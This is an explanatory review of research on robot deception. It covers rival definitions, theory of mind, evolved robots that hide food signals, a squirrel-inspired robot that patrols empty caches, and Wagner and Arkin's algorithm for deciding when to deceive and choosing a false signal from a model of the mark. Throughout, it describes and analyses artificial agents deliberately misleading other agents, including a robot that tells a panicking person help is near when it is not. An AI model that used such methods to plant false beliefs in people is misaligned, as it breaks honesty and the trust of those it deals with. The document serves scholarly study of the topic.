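# Deceptive robots: what a robot must know about another agent's beliefs in order to deceive it

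## What counts as acting deceptively

Robot deception is the branch of robotics that deals with machines misleading other agents, human or artificial, by what they do, show or say. It borrows from biology, game theory, military theory and child psychology, and people in those fields mean different things by "deception". The agent a deceiver tries to mislead is called the mark. Misleading people about what a robot is, for example by feigning emotion, is a different question from misleading them about the world or the robot's goals. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) treat the first question separately in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*.

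In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin describe a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stand on the way to three hiding places. The hider drives as if heading for the centre, knocks over the red marker, changes course after passing the markers, and hides on the left. The seeker finds the red marker on the floor and searches the centre.

Knocking over a marker is not in itself deceptive. The hider sometimes hit a marker by accident and gave away its position, and sometimes aimed for the red marker and missed. Such errors can also give a seeker a false belief, but they are not deception because the robot did not select the act for that effect.

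Concealment means keeping information from the target, so whether an act conceals or signals something depends partly on what the target takes it to mean. For example, in most of its practice runs to the right-hand hiding place, the hiding robot had left all the markers standing. If it avoided every marker again, it would seem to be concealing where it went, but a seeker that had learned this pattern would infer that it had gone right.

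A false communication is any signal, trace or movement that conveys something untrue, with or without words. The red marker becomes a false communication as soon as it falls, even if no seeker ever comes. The definitions of deception differ on what else they require.

### Rival definitions

The broadest definition comes from biology. Bond and Robinson, in a 1988 article on the evolution of deception, called it "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin adopted this wording because it covers unconscious and unintentional deception as well as deliberate deception. Their example is a grasshopper with the colours of rock and moss. In their account, the deceiver selects and transmits a false communication, then the target, or mark, receives and interprets it, and the interpretation affects what the mark does next. In the grasshopper's case, biological processes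 select the communication. Since the communication only has to tend to benefit the deceiver, a grasshopper that a bird catches anyway still has deceptive colouring. The definition excludes accidents that help nobody and false signals that benefit only the mark.

Economists start from the target's reasoning. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them". Wagner and Arkin quote a later version, in which deceivers "manipulate beliefs". Ettinger and Jehiel illustrate their definition with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The mother goat tells her kids that they will know the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The wolf learns of both tests, softens his voice, whitens his paw, and gets in. The kids' rule is good in general, but it fails against a visitor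 who knows it.

Their model of eye contact puts numbers on this mistake. Let a share $p$ of people be non-manipulative. These people enjoy eye contact and always make it. Manipulative people find it slightly costly, so they make it only when the other person has a decision worth influencing, which happens in a share $s$ of encounters. Someone who knows only how often each type makes eye contact overall will conclude, on seeing it, that the chance of facing a non-manipulative person is

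$$\frac{p}{p + s(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.25, the formula gives 0.8. But everybody makes eye contact in the encounters where a decision is at stake, so it carries no information there and the right answer is still 0.5. A mark who grants favours only above, say, 0.7 will therefore grant one to a manipulator. The mark calculates correctly but lumps together two kinds of encounter that call for different conclusions.

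This definition excludes the grasshopper, which does not choose its colour to exploit anyone's inference. For that reason, Wagner and Arkin did not adopt the definition.

Ştefan Sarkadi models deception between software agents that argue with one another. In Castagna, Mosca and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), Sarkadi defines deception as the intention to make a target believe something that the deceiver believes to be false, "with the aim of achieving an ulterior goal or desire". One of the agents is a car dealer that misleads a customer in order to sell a car, but the ulterior goal can be as slight as wanting the target to hold the false belief. Because the definition describes an intention, an attempt that fools nobody still counts as deception. Sarkadi also uses the phrase "unintended deception" for cases where a target ends up with a false belief although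 the speaker did not try to deceive them, which the definition, taken strictly, rules out. The phrase suggests how strongly people are inclined, in ordinary usage, to judge deception by its effect on the target.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying, deception and benefit to the deceiver, which the other definitions combine. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, and a speaker can tell one without predicting how the audience will react. Deception requires such a prediction, because a sender deceives when they expect a message to lead the receiver to beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Sobel reserves the word "bluff" for deception that benefits the sender. The red marker has no accepted meaning in any language, so using it cannot be a lie, but it can be deceptive.

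*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on how a weaker reasoner might limit manipulation by a stronger one, gives the most demanding definition. Under this definition, the deceiver must expect to gain from one specific false inference, and the victim must make that inference.

### The conditions in dispute

Whether a robot acts deceptively may depend on four conditions: the mark holds a false belief, the deceiver benefits, the deceiver represents the mark's belief, and the deceiver intends to produce the false belief. When the mark is a machine, its "belief" can simply be the stored estimate that guides its choice, such as a probability for each corridor.

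| Definition | False belief in the mark | Benefit to the deceiver | Representation of the mark's belief | Intention to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Robinson | Not stated | Yes, as a tendency | No | No |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | Yes, an erroneous inference | Yes, as the aim | Implied | Yes |
| Sarkadi | Aimed at; need not occur | Any further goal will do | Yes | Yes |
| Sobel | Yes, by the deceiver's own model | No | Yes | Not stated |
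| *ℵ-IPOMDP* | Yes | Yes, as an expectation | Yes | Yes |

The grasshopper meets the conditions on the left of this table and fails those on the right. A rescue robot can do nearly the opposite. Wagner and Arkin suggest that one might have to deceive a panicking victim to calm them. Suppose it says help is two minutes away when help is an hour away, and only the victim benefits from the calm. The victim then holds a false belief that the robot predicted and intended. Sarkadi and Sobel would call this deception, but a strict reading of Bond and Robinson would exclude it because the robot gains nothing.

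Luck also makes some cases hard to classify. Wagner and Arkin's hider sometimes knocked over the wrong markers and still escaped. If the seeker then went to an empty corridor that the hider had never tried to suggest, the hider had intended to mislead and the seeker had a false belief, but it was not the belief the hider had intended to cause.

Even the condition that looks simplest, a false belief, is contested when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose a poker player knows that an opponent's large bets are bluffs exactly a quarter of the time. When the opponent bluffs, the player thinks there is a 75% chance of a strong hand. That is the best estimate the evidence allows, but the hand is actually weak. Sobel counts cases like this as deception because the player's belief would have been closer to the truth if the opponent had not bet. Ettinger and Jehiel hold that an agent who correctly understands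 the other side's strategy cannot be deceived. The disagreement matters most when the target has had time to learn the deceiver's habits.

Only the third condition, representation, bears on what a robot must know. Wagner and Arkin argue that a deceiver always needs specific knowledge of the mark, but that this knowledge need not be explicit. Colour camouflage works only on an animal or machine that sees colour, so it will not fool a robot that relies on infrared. In that sense, the grasshopper's body carries information about its predators' eyes. This is a fair point about information, but calling it "knowledge" stretches the word. Nothing in the grasshopper represents what a particular bird currently believes, or would change if the bird had already seen through the disguise.

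Perhaps no definition will fit every case. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) concluded that deceptions share at best a family resemblance, with no set of features common to all of them. There is also a practical reason to keep the conditions separate. If the definition requires a representation of the mark's belief, then a robot needs one in order to deceive, and no experiment could show otherwise. Bond and Robinson's definition leaves the question open. One can build a robot with no model of any other agent, test whether it benefits from sending false signals, and then measure how much adding a model helps.

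### Theory of mind and orders of belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. The classic test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. Children aged three to nine watched a sketch in which a protagonist put an object in one place and left. While the protagonist was away, the object was moved to another place. The children then had to indicate where the protagonist would look for it on returning.

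The test works because the child knows where the object is, so a child who answers from the facts picks the second place. Only a child who keeps track of what the protagonist saw and did not see picks the first. According to the original abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, no child aged three to four answered correctly in both sketches, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the errors in the middle group came from children who could not remember where the object had started.

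Wimmer and Perner extended the story to deception by having the protagonist try to mislead a rival about the object's location. Because the protagonist believed the object was in the first place, the protagonist should have sent the rival to the second, where it really was. Children who had passed the first question got this right, along with the matching question about informing a friend, 85% of the time. The protagonist deceives by Sarkadi's standard, because the intent is to create a false belief, but Bond and Robinson would not count this as false communication, because what the rival hears is true.

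Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, restate Wimmer and Perner's reason for linking deception to theory of mind, which is that a deceiver has to make the other person's false belief a sub-goal of a larger plan. This holds for planned deception, but a misleading act doesn't by itself show that the agent reasoned about another's beliefs. A robot that followed the fixed rule "hit the red marker, then turn left" would leave the same trace on the floor as one that reasoned about the seeker, so researchers need separate tests for belief representation.

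A first-order belief is about the world, such as the seeker's belief that the hider is in the centre. A second-order belief is about another agent's belief, such as the hider's belief that the seeker believes this. Psychologists name their tasks after the belief that the child has to attribute to someone else, so the plain false-belief task is called "first-order", even though a child who passes it holds a second-order belief.

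Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, gave children a false-belief task with both first-order and second-order questions. Max puts a marble in a box and leaves, and the experimenter moves it to another box. The child is asked what Max will say if someone asks him where the marble is, and what he will say if someone asks whether he knows where it is. The second question is harder because the child must see that Max wrongly thinks he knows. Of 129 children, 70 passed at least one first-order question but failed both second-order ones. Earlier work had estimated that the second-order ability develops about two years after the first-order one.

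The extra level matters to a deceiver when the mark is judging the deceiver. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives an example from a team game in which players conceal their roles. A red player has a chance to shoot towards the blue side's general. If blue knows that red can see the general, the shot reveals red's role. If blue is unaware of the general, red may be able to shoot without revealing anything. Red therefore has to consider what blue thinks red can see, as well as what blue thinks about the battlefield.

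Reasoning about what another agent knows can in principle go on forever. In Wagner and Arkin's example of a false trail of mud, the deceiver knows the trail is fake, the target knows that the deceiver knows, the deceiver knows that too, and so on. But the hidden-role paper stops at the second order, citing earlier work in which agents that reasoned at the first and second orders beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, while higher orders added little.

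### Showing the false and hiding the true

Deceptions can also be sorted by method. The military strategists Bell and Whaley defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality" and held that there are only two ways to bring it about: simulation, which shows something false, as the red marker does, and dissimulation, which hides something true. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises this scheme. Most real deceptions combine the two methods. The grasshopper's colours, for example, hide the insect by making it look like moss.

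Liu and colleagues give a clearer example of hiding. A driver in Paris has three possible destinations. The mark is an observer, who only watches and tries to infer the real one. The driver takes a road that makes some progress towards all three but isn't the best route to any. When one destination stops being plausible, the driver keeps the other two plausible for as long as possible.

If this kind of hiding works perfectly, the observer ends up undecided and holds no false belief. By Sarkadi's definition, it is therefore deception only if the driver also intends the observer to believe something false. Sobel's definition can count it as deception, since an honest route would have left the observer closer to the truth.

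Hiding the truth and showing something false may also differ in how much the deceiver has to know. To show something false, a robot must choose a specific wrong conclusion and guess which evidence will lead its target to it. Liu and colleagues describe their two methods of hiding as having no explicit model of an observer. This is slightly overstated, because one of them estimates at every step how probable each goal would look from outside. But that estimate comes from the agent's own knowledge of good routes and includes nothing about any particular observer's senses, history or suspicions.

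### One encounter or many

One-shot deception takes place in a single encounter, after which neither side updates its model of the other. Wagner and Arkin ran all their hide-and-seek games this way, partly to keep the experiment from becoming a contest between learning algorithms. A single encounter is the easiest setting for a deceiver because the trick only has to work once.

Repeated deception targets the same mark in separate encounters, and the mark can learn between them. A seeker that has followed a fallen red marker to an empty corridor has a reason to treat the next one differently. Persistent deception keeps a mark misled through the many steps of one encounter. The driver in Paris faces this problem, because every turn gives the observer new evidence before the journey ends. The two can occur together, and "sustained deception" is a common name for both.

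Over a longer interaction, it doesn't make sense to judge each signal separately, because true signals can make a sender look trustworthy before it lies. *ℵ-IPOMDP* therefore defines the planting of false beliefs over a set of trials within the interaction. In an experiment with human subjects, reported in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), senders reported to receivers over several periods, one of which mattered more than the others. Roughly a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth up to the key period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than any other observed strategy, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution when the key period came.

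## Robots that mislead without modelling anyone

Under Bond and Robinson's definition, a deceiver only has to send a false signal that tends to benefit it. Researchers in Lausanne and at Georgia Tech have built robots that do this, or something close to it, using software that doesn't represent the target's beliefs. The Lausanne group let the behaviour evolve, and the Georgia Tech group copied it from squirrels.

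### Evolved robots that hide their food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten small tracked robots at random in a square arena three metres across. Food and poison stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light visible from anywhere in the arena, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. For every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on food and lost one if it was on poison. Each robot also had a ring of lights that could glow blue, and a camera that detected other robots' blue light from all sides. Glowing did not directly affect a robot's score. But only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so attracting others there could lower a robot's score.

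A very simple neural network drove each robot. Ten inputs fed straight into three outputs, with no layer in between. Two inputs registered food and poison underfoot and faded within a few seconds of leaving the paper. The other eight gave the amount of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Two outputs set the speeds of the tracks, and the third switched the blue light on whenever its value was above zero. Each output was

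$$y_j = \tanh\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs and the $w_{ij}$ are connection weights. The 30 weights made up the robot's genome and stayed fixed for its whole life. Such a network has nowhere to record what another robot has seen, where it is heading or what it expects to find.

One hundred colonies of ten robots evolved for 500 generations in a physics simulation, starting from random weights. After ten one-minute trials, a fifth of the robots supplied the genes for the next generation: the 200 highest scorers under individual selection, or all the members of the 20 best colonies under colony selection. Each new colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, along with controls in which the blue lights were disabled. They later loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which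 behaved like the simulated ones.

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) reports that colonies that could glow did 7% to 17% better than the controls in three of the four combinations. Clones under colony selection came to glow near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling runs and avoided it in seven of the eight poison-signalling runs.

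Unrelated robots under individual selection were the exception. They tended to glow when far from the food, and their colonies did 4.7% worse than the controls. To measure attraction, Floreano and colleagues put each robot half a metre from a stationary glowing one and checked half a second later whether it had moved closer. In 17 of the 20 runs, the unrelated robots still tended to approach the light, which the researchers had not expected.

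### From accidental cue to suppressed signal

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, explained this by measuring how much the blue light revealed about the food in each generation. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to dimmest in blue, and let $p_q$ be the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$. The information in the light is then

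$$I = \frac{\ln 4 + \sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q}{\ln 4}.$$

This measure is 0 when the light gives no information about where the food is, and 1 when the food always lies in the quarter of the same rank. It would also be 1 if the food always lay in the dimmest quarter, because a robot could then find it by driving away from the light. A signal that is always false is therefore as useful as a true one if the receiver has evolved to reverse it.

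At first the robots glowed about half the time, wherever they were. As selection made them better at finding the food and staying there, they gathered around it, and their blue light became concentrated there too. The light had become an accidental cue, and robots that drove towards it found food sooner. The information it gave about the food's location peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. That is roughly the value expected if the food lay in the brightest quarter half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by chance.

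The newcomers crowded the food, which hurt the robots already feeding. A robot that stayed dark near the food had fewer rivals, scored higher and was more likely to pass on its weights. The information that the light gave about the food's location fell steeply until generation 46, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to glow near the food than near the poison. Following the light became less useful, so attraction to blue, which had risen until generation 36, declined until about generation 200. When the researchers forced the robots to glow at random in a comparison experiment, attraction kept rising, which is good evidence that the receivers were responding to the change in the signal.

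Glowing at the food did not disappear entirely, because as the robots' attraction to the light weakened, fewer followed it and a robot lost less by glowing. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never glowed at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. So many robots were feeding that even this occasional light revealed the location, and a mild attraction to blue still helped robots find it.

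Crowding affects clones as well, but a clone that loses its place at the food loses it to a robot with the same genes. W. D. Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology says that selection favours a helpful act when

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the others and $r$ is their relatedness. Among unrelated robots $r$ is 0, so a costly signal never pays. Among clones $r$ is 1, and the signal pays whenever the others gain more than the signaller loses. Colony selection has a similar effect on unrelated robots, since a robot's genes get through only if its whole colony does well, and pushing out a colony-mate doesn't help with that.

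Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested this explanation at five levels of relatedness, with groups of eight robots and room for six at the food. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably the light indicated food (a correlation of 0.58) and the better the robots foraged. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on foraging. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* similarly found, in a selection experiment on bacteria, that lower relatedness reduced expression of a gene involved in producing a chemical signal.

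### Did the unrelated robots deceive?

The 2007 paper called the unrelated robots' strategy "deceptive". Mitri's thesis describes the same result without that word, and treats a signal as deceptive only if receivers end up worse off than if they had not perceived it. In the later experiment with blind robots, unrelated robots that could see blue light did worse than those that could not, so the signals meet this condition.

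The harm was very uneven, though. Mitri attributes the drop to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for robots with the best response. But even if every other robot had scored 0.29, the extreme ones would have lowered the average by only about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% drop.

A robot that glows far from the food can draw a rival to an empty spot, which is false communication, while a robot that stays dark beside the food only hides something true. Most of the deception seems to have been of this second kind, since the light overall was still weakly associated with the food's location. The receivers' "beliefs" are also figurative, because a receiver has no estimate of where the food is, only weights that turn it towards blue light.

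### A robot that guards its stores like a squirrel

The squirrel-inspired robot is a clearer case because the agent it deceives does reach a false conclusion. Biologists had observed that tree squirrels patrol the places where they store food, but visit empty places when a possible thief is near. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin wrote this behaviour into a finite-state controller, a fixed set of behaviours with triggers that switch between them.

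| State | What the robot does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Wanders about | A yellow object (food) comes into view |
| Storing | Picks up the item, takes it to a cache chosen by weighted random draw, and drops it | The item is dropped; once any cache holds enough, patrolling begins |
| True patrol | Drives between caches, favouring fuller ones, and waits one second per stored item | An orange patch (the competitor) comes into view |
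| False patrol | Drives between empty locations, all equally likely, and waits at each for a preset time | The orange patch is no longer in view |

The competitor is a second robot, which wanders until it sees the squirrel robot and then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. In the physical experiments, the competitor treats a stay of more than three seconds as a visit to a cache. It then drives to the spot and checks for food by colour. If it finds none, it goes back to wandering and keeps no record of having been there.

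A long stop at an empty location is therefore a false communication tailored to one particular rule, but the squirrel robot does not represent that rule. It registers the competitor only as something orange in view, so it would presumably behave the same way around an orange ball. Its behavior also doesn't depend on whether the competitor is looking.

Shim and Arkin simulated a squirrel robot with three real caches and three empty locations, running each condition 30 times. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to start stealing when the squirrel robot used false patrols and 7.69 minutes when it did not, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.0009$).

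The test with two physical robots was much smaller, with two real caches and three empty locations. For each time limit from one to ten minutes, the researchers counted the runs, out of five, in which the competitor found a real cache.

| Time limit (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts with false patrols | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Thefts without | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

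The two conditions differ only at three and four minutes. With five runs each, either difference could be due to chance, although both are in the same direction as in the simulation. At best the trick delays the thief for a minute or two. That can still be useful. Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a robot guarding supplies could use such patrols to gain time until reinforcements arrive.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

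Neither system imagines anything, so both are counterexamples to the usual view of what deception requires, if that view is about what goes on inside the deceiver. The same article states the view as "you have to be able to imagine how they're going to interpret" your actions.

Wagner and Arkin argue that a deceiver always needs specific knowledge of the mark. They can answer these examples with the point they make about camouflage, that this knowledge can be tacit. The Lausanne robots' knowledge would then lie in the weights that selection tuned, and the squirrel robot's in the program its designers wrote.

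A false signal works only if it fits its target. Each of these tricks depends on particular facts about the target's senses and habits, and stops working when those facts change.

The grasshopper sits still even when its colours fail to hide it, whether from infrared sensors or from a bird that has learned to peck at every moss-coloured lump.

Staying dark near the food is useful only against robots that can see blue light and tend to approach it. In the blind populations, the light could not attract rivals, so there was no selection pressure to suppress it, and among unrelated robots it remained a better guide to the food than in the sighted populations. By the end of the 2009 experiment, however, about a third of the robots were avoiding blue light. A robot that glows in an empty part of the arena drives these robots away from there, possibly towards the food. The glowing robot cannot adjust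 to this, because its weights never change. Only its descendants can adjust, which took dozens of generations in the experiment.

The squirrel robot's trick is the easiest of the three to defeat. A competitor that could detect food from a distance would not need to watch the robot at all. One that took a stop for a cache only if it lasted longer than the robot's preset wait would never be fooled by a false stop. One that remembered where it had already looked would rule out the three empty locations after one visit each. A competitor that noticed the change of route could search only the places the robot doesn't visit while the competitor is present, so the false patrol would help it find the food. A competitor watching from outside the robot's view would see the true patrol.

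So information about the mark has to come from somewhere. Shim and Arkin supplied it for the squirrel robot by writing both the competitor's rule and the behaviour that exploits it. They had an explicit model of the mark, and the robot did not need one. The Lausanne robots are a harder case because no person supplied the information. The researchers only ranked robots by score, and they were surprised that receivers remained attracted to blue. The information came from hundreds of generations of trials against real receivers, in which robots whose signals were poorly suited to those receivers left fewer offspring.

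The reply concedes the claim that most people would have taken the thesis to make. If tacit knowledge is enough, a robot can deceive without representing the mark, its beliefs or even the fact that there is a mark. The thesis also risks becoming empty. Any trick that works must fit its mark in some way, so if fitting counts as knowing, every successful deceiver knows about its mark by definition. But fit doesn't imply knowledge, since a key fits its lock without knowing anything about locks.

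It is more useful to ask what a deceiver can do with the information it carries. A robot with an explicit partner model can update it with new evidence about a particular mark and choose a different signal. The information built into these robots supports only one trick, against the kind of mark they evolved or were designed to deceive, and they cannot detect when the trick has stopped working. If its competitor works out the trick, the squirrel robot will keep driving from one empty location to the next for as long as it sees orange.

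## Two robots playing hide-and-seek

The squirrel robot treats every competitor alike. Wagner and Arkin gave their hiding robot a stored description of its opponent and a procedure that uses this description to choose a false signal. They wanted to test whether a robot deceives better when it knows more about its opponent. In their running example, attackers are about to overrun a military base, and a valuable robot there has to hide. It can lay muddy tracks to a place where it isn't hiding, but first it has to decide whether the situation calls for deception.

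### When to deceive

The robot represents a situation as an outcome matrix, a table with one player's possible actions along the side and the other's along the top. Each cell gives each player's gain or loss from that pair of actions. In the three-corridor game, the seeker gains 10 points and the hider loses 10 if the seeker searches the hider's corridor. If the seeker searches another corridor, the seeker loses 10 and the hider gains 10.

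To fill in the matrix, the robot needs a description of itself and a description of the mark, called the partner model. The partner model contains features for recognising the partner again (for a person, hair colour, height and age), a list of the partner's possible actions, and the partner's payoff for each pair of actions. Wagner had earlier written an algorithm that builds such models through repeated interaction, but in hide-and-seek the hider starts with a model that already contains the correct actions and payoffs.

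Interdependence theory, which comes from social psychology, classifies situations by the pattern of outcomes in the matrix. Wagner and Arkin use two of its four measures. Interdependence ($\alpha$) is the extent to which a player's outcomes depend on what the other player does. Correspondence ($\beta$) runs from 1, when the players' interests coincide, to −1, when one player's gain is the other's loss. A situation warrants deception if

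$$\alpha > k_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta < k_2,$$

where the designer sets the thresholds $k_1$ and $k_2$ for the application.

Both conditions come from Bond and Robinson's definition. A false signal can benefit the deceiver only if the mark's choice affects the deceiver's outcome, so interdependence must be high. Wagner and Arkin argue that if the two had the same interests, a true signal would serve them both, so a false one implies conflict. Their example of a rescue robot calming a panicking victim fits this awkwardly, since both presumably want the victim to survive. Deceiving the victim would pass the test only if the matrix included some conflict, such as the victim wanting to run when the robot needs them to stay put.

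The published values for five standard situations match a simple calculation. Correspondence is the correlation between the two players' outcomes across the four cells. Interdependence is the share of the variation in a player's outcomes that the player's own choice does not explain by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player gets 8 if both cooperate, 4 if neither does, 12 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Changing one's own action shifts one's outcome by 4, while a change by the other player shifts it by 8, so

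$$\alpha = \frac{8^2}{4^2 + 8^2} = 0.8.$$

The two posted copies of the paper use different thresholds. Wagner and Arkin originally set $k_1$ at 0.66 and $k_2$ at −0.33. The last two columns below apply each copy's thresholds to the values in the table.

| Situation | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Published verdict | With $k_1 = 0.66$ | With $k_1 = 0.49$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No | No |
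| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No | No | No |

The Competitive situation fails the original test, even though it is a pure contest, where one would most expect deception. The corrected copy lowers $k_1$ to 0.49, which makes the published verdict right, but its explanation of the Cooperative case now wrongly treats 0.5 as less than 0.49. The Cooperative verdict is still correct because a correspondence of 1.0 fails the other condition.

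The test still cannot separate Chicken from Trust, because both have the same two values. With the payoffs in the table, its verdict on Chicken is against deception. Wagner and Arkin call Chicken a borderline case that depends on the payoff of the risky action. They offer the five verdicts as preliminary evidence that the test identifies the situations in which people deceive. This is weak support, because they compared the verdicts only with their own account of human behaviour, and one of the thresholds had to be changed to make the two match.

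A simulation estimated the value of deception by having two agents choose actions from 1,000 two-by-two matrices of random numbers. The test's conditions for deception were met in 19.1% of the matrices. In those cases, the deceiver chose from the true matrix while the mark chose from a false one. The deceiver earned significantly more on average than an agent that never deceived ($p < 0.01$), even if the mark accepted the false matrix only 80% of the time.

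The researchers fixed how often the mark was fooled, so this result shows the value of successful deception, but not whether a robot can achieve it. They also didn't include a comparison agent that deceived without first applying the test, so the result doesn't show that the test identifies the right occasions for deception.

Both copies give the same figure, 19.1%. If interdependence works as calculated above, random matrices should pass about 20% of the time with a threshold of 0.66 and about 24% with 0.49, so the simulation probably used the old threshold of 0.66. Hide-and-seek easily passes either version of the test, because the same calculation gives it an interdependence of 1 and a correspondence of −1.

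So far, the robot has used no information about the mark's beliefs. It needs only the mark's actions and payoffs to conclude that deception would benefit it.

### Choosing the false signal

Suppose there are two corridors and the hider has chosen the left one. In the true matrix, which gives the actual outcomes, the seeker gains 10 by searching left and loses 10 by searching right. Only the hider knows this matrix. The induced matrix is the one the hider wants the seeker to believe.

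To construct it, the robot finds the mark's action that would hurt the robot most, $a_{\min}$, which here is searching left. It subtracts a constant from the mark's outcome for that action and adds a constant to the mark's outcome for every other action:

$$\tilde{O}(a_{\min}) = O'(a_{\min}) - k_1, \qquad \tilde{O}(a) = O'(a) + k_2 \ \text{ for all other } a.$$

Here $O'$ is the true matrix and $\tilde{O}$ the induced one. These constants are unrelated to the thresholds, although the paper uses the same letters for both.

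| Seeker's action | True outcome | Induced, both constants 10 | Induced, both constants 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Search right | −10 | 0 | +10 |

The original copy illustrates this step with constants of 10, which would leave the seeker indifferent between the corridors. The corrected copy uses 20, the value given for the experiments in both copies. The true outcomes differ by 20 points, so the constants must add up to more than 20 to reverse the seeker's preference. If they are too large, however, no available signal could produce the matrix.

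The induced matrix is a target that the robot's signal may only approximate. For each false communication on its list, the robot predicts how the signal would change the partner model, works out the resulting matrix, and compares it with the target. It then sends the signal that gives the closest match and uses the true matrix to choose its own action.

Wagner and Arkin first compared matrices cell by cell, but this gave differences that would not affect the mark's choice as much weight as those that would. They got a better measure by averaging the mark's outcomes for each action over all the places the hider might be, and comparing those averages.

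In the prediction step, the part that concerns the mark's mind, the robot uses a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which ones influence which, with a probability attached to each link. In the simulated game, the hider's corridor influences three kinds of evidence: a heat signature, a sound and visible tracks. The robot can also use the network in reverse, to estimate the corridor from the evidence.

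In the published example, the hider considers placing all three cues on the right. The network gives a probability of 0.931 for the right-hand corridor and 0.0345 for each of the others. These are the numbers one gets if the corridors start out equally likely and each cue is three times as likely to appear in the hider's corridor as in either of the others. Three independent cues that agree then favour the right by $3^3$, or 27, to 1 over each alternative:

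$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{three cues on the right}) = \frac{27}{27 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.931.$$

The hider multiplies the seeker's outcomes by these probabilities. Searching the right corridor is worth $0.931 \times 10 - 0.069 \times 10 = 8.62$ points to the seeker on average, and searching either other corridor is worth −9.31. The hider therefore expects the seeker to go right, and can safely hide on the left or in the centre.

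Under the same assumptions, a single cue would give the right-hand corridor a probability of 0.6, still enough to make it the seeker's best choice. A cue that the seeker can't detect would leave each corridor's probability at one third. The hider therefore benefits from knowing which sensors the seeker has.

### What the hider gains by asking questions

The simulation tested this with eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including a seeker with no sensors. The hider picked a corridor at random, then selected one type of false cue and a place to put it. Beforehand, the hider could ask between zero and three questions about the seeker's sensors, such as whether the seeker had infrared. The seeker always answered truthfully.

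Wagner and Arkin found that the hider escaped in 78% of games when it asked no questions and in 95% when it asked all three, a significant difference ($p < 0.01$). They report margins of error of 5 and 3 points and describe thirty runs for each number of questions. Thirty games would give much wider margins, so they probably ran thirty against each of the eight types. That would make 240 games for each number of questions, which would fit the reported margins well.

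The results are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose that a seeker always follows a cue it can detect and otherwise guesses, in which case the hider escapes two times in three. A hider that knows nothing picks a cue that the seeker can detect half the time, so it should escape in

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 83\%$$

of games. A hider with full knowledge fools all seven types that have a sensor and depends on luck against the eighth, which gives

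$$\tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 96\%.$$

On the same assumptions, one question should raise the rate to about 92% and two questions to 96%. A third question would not raise it further, because a hider that has heard "no" twice will try the remaining cue whatever the answer. The hider needs to know only one sensor that the seeker has.

The hider needs to know even this only because it can fake just one cue at a time. A hider that placed heat, sound and tracks together, as in the worked example, would fool every seeker with at least one sensor, and would reach the same 96% without finding out anything about the seeker. Knowledge of the mark therefore helps most when signals are scarce or hard to produce, or when a signal that would fool one mark would alert another.

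Paradoxically, the seeker did worse with a sensor than without one. The hider escaped a seeker with no sensors about 66% of the time, as expected by chance, and escaped a seeker with one sensor significantly more often ($p < 0.01$). Adding a second sensor made no significant difference.

This depends on how the simulation works, because the false cue is a seeker's only evidence. In the real world, a second sensor might detect the hider's actual tracks or the sound of its motors, which would contradict the false cue.

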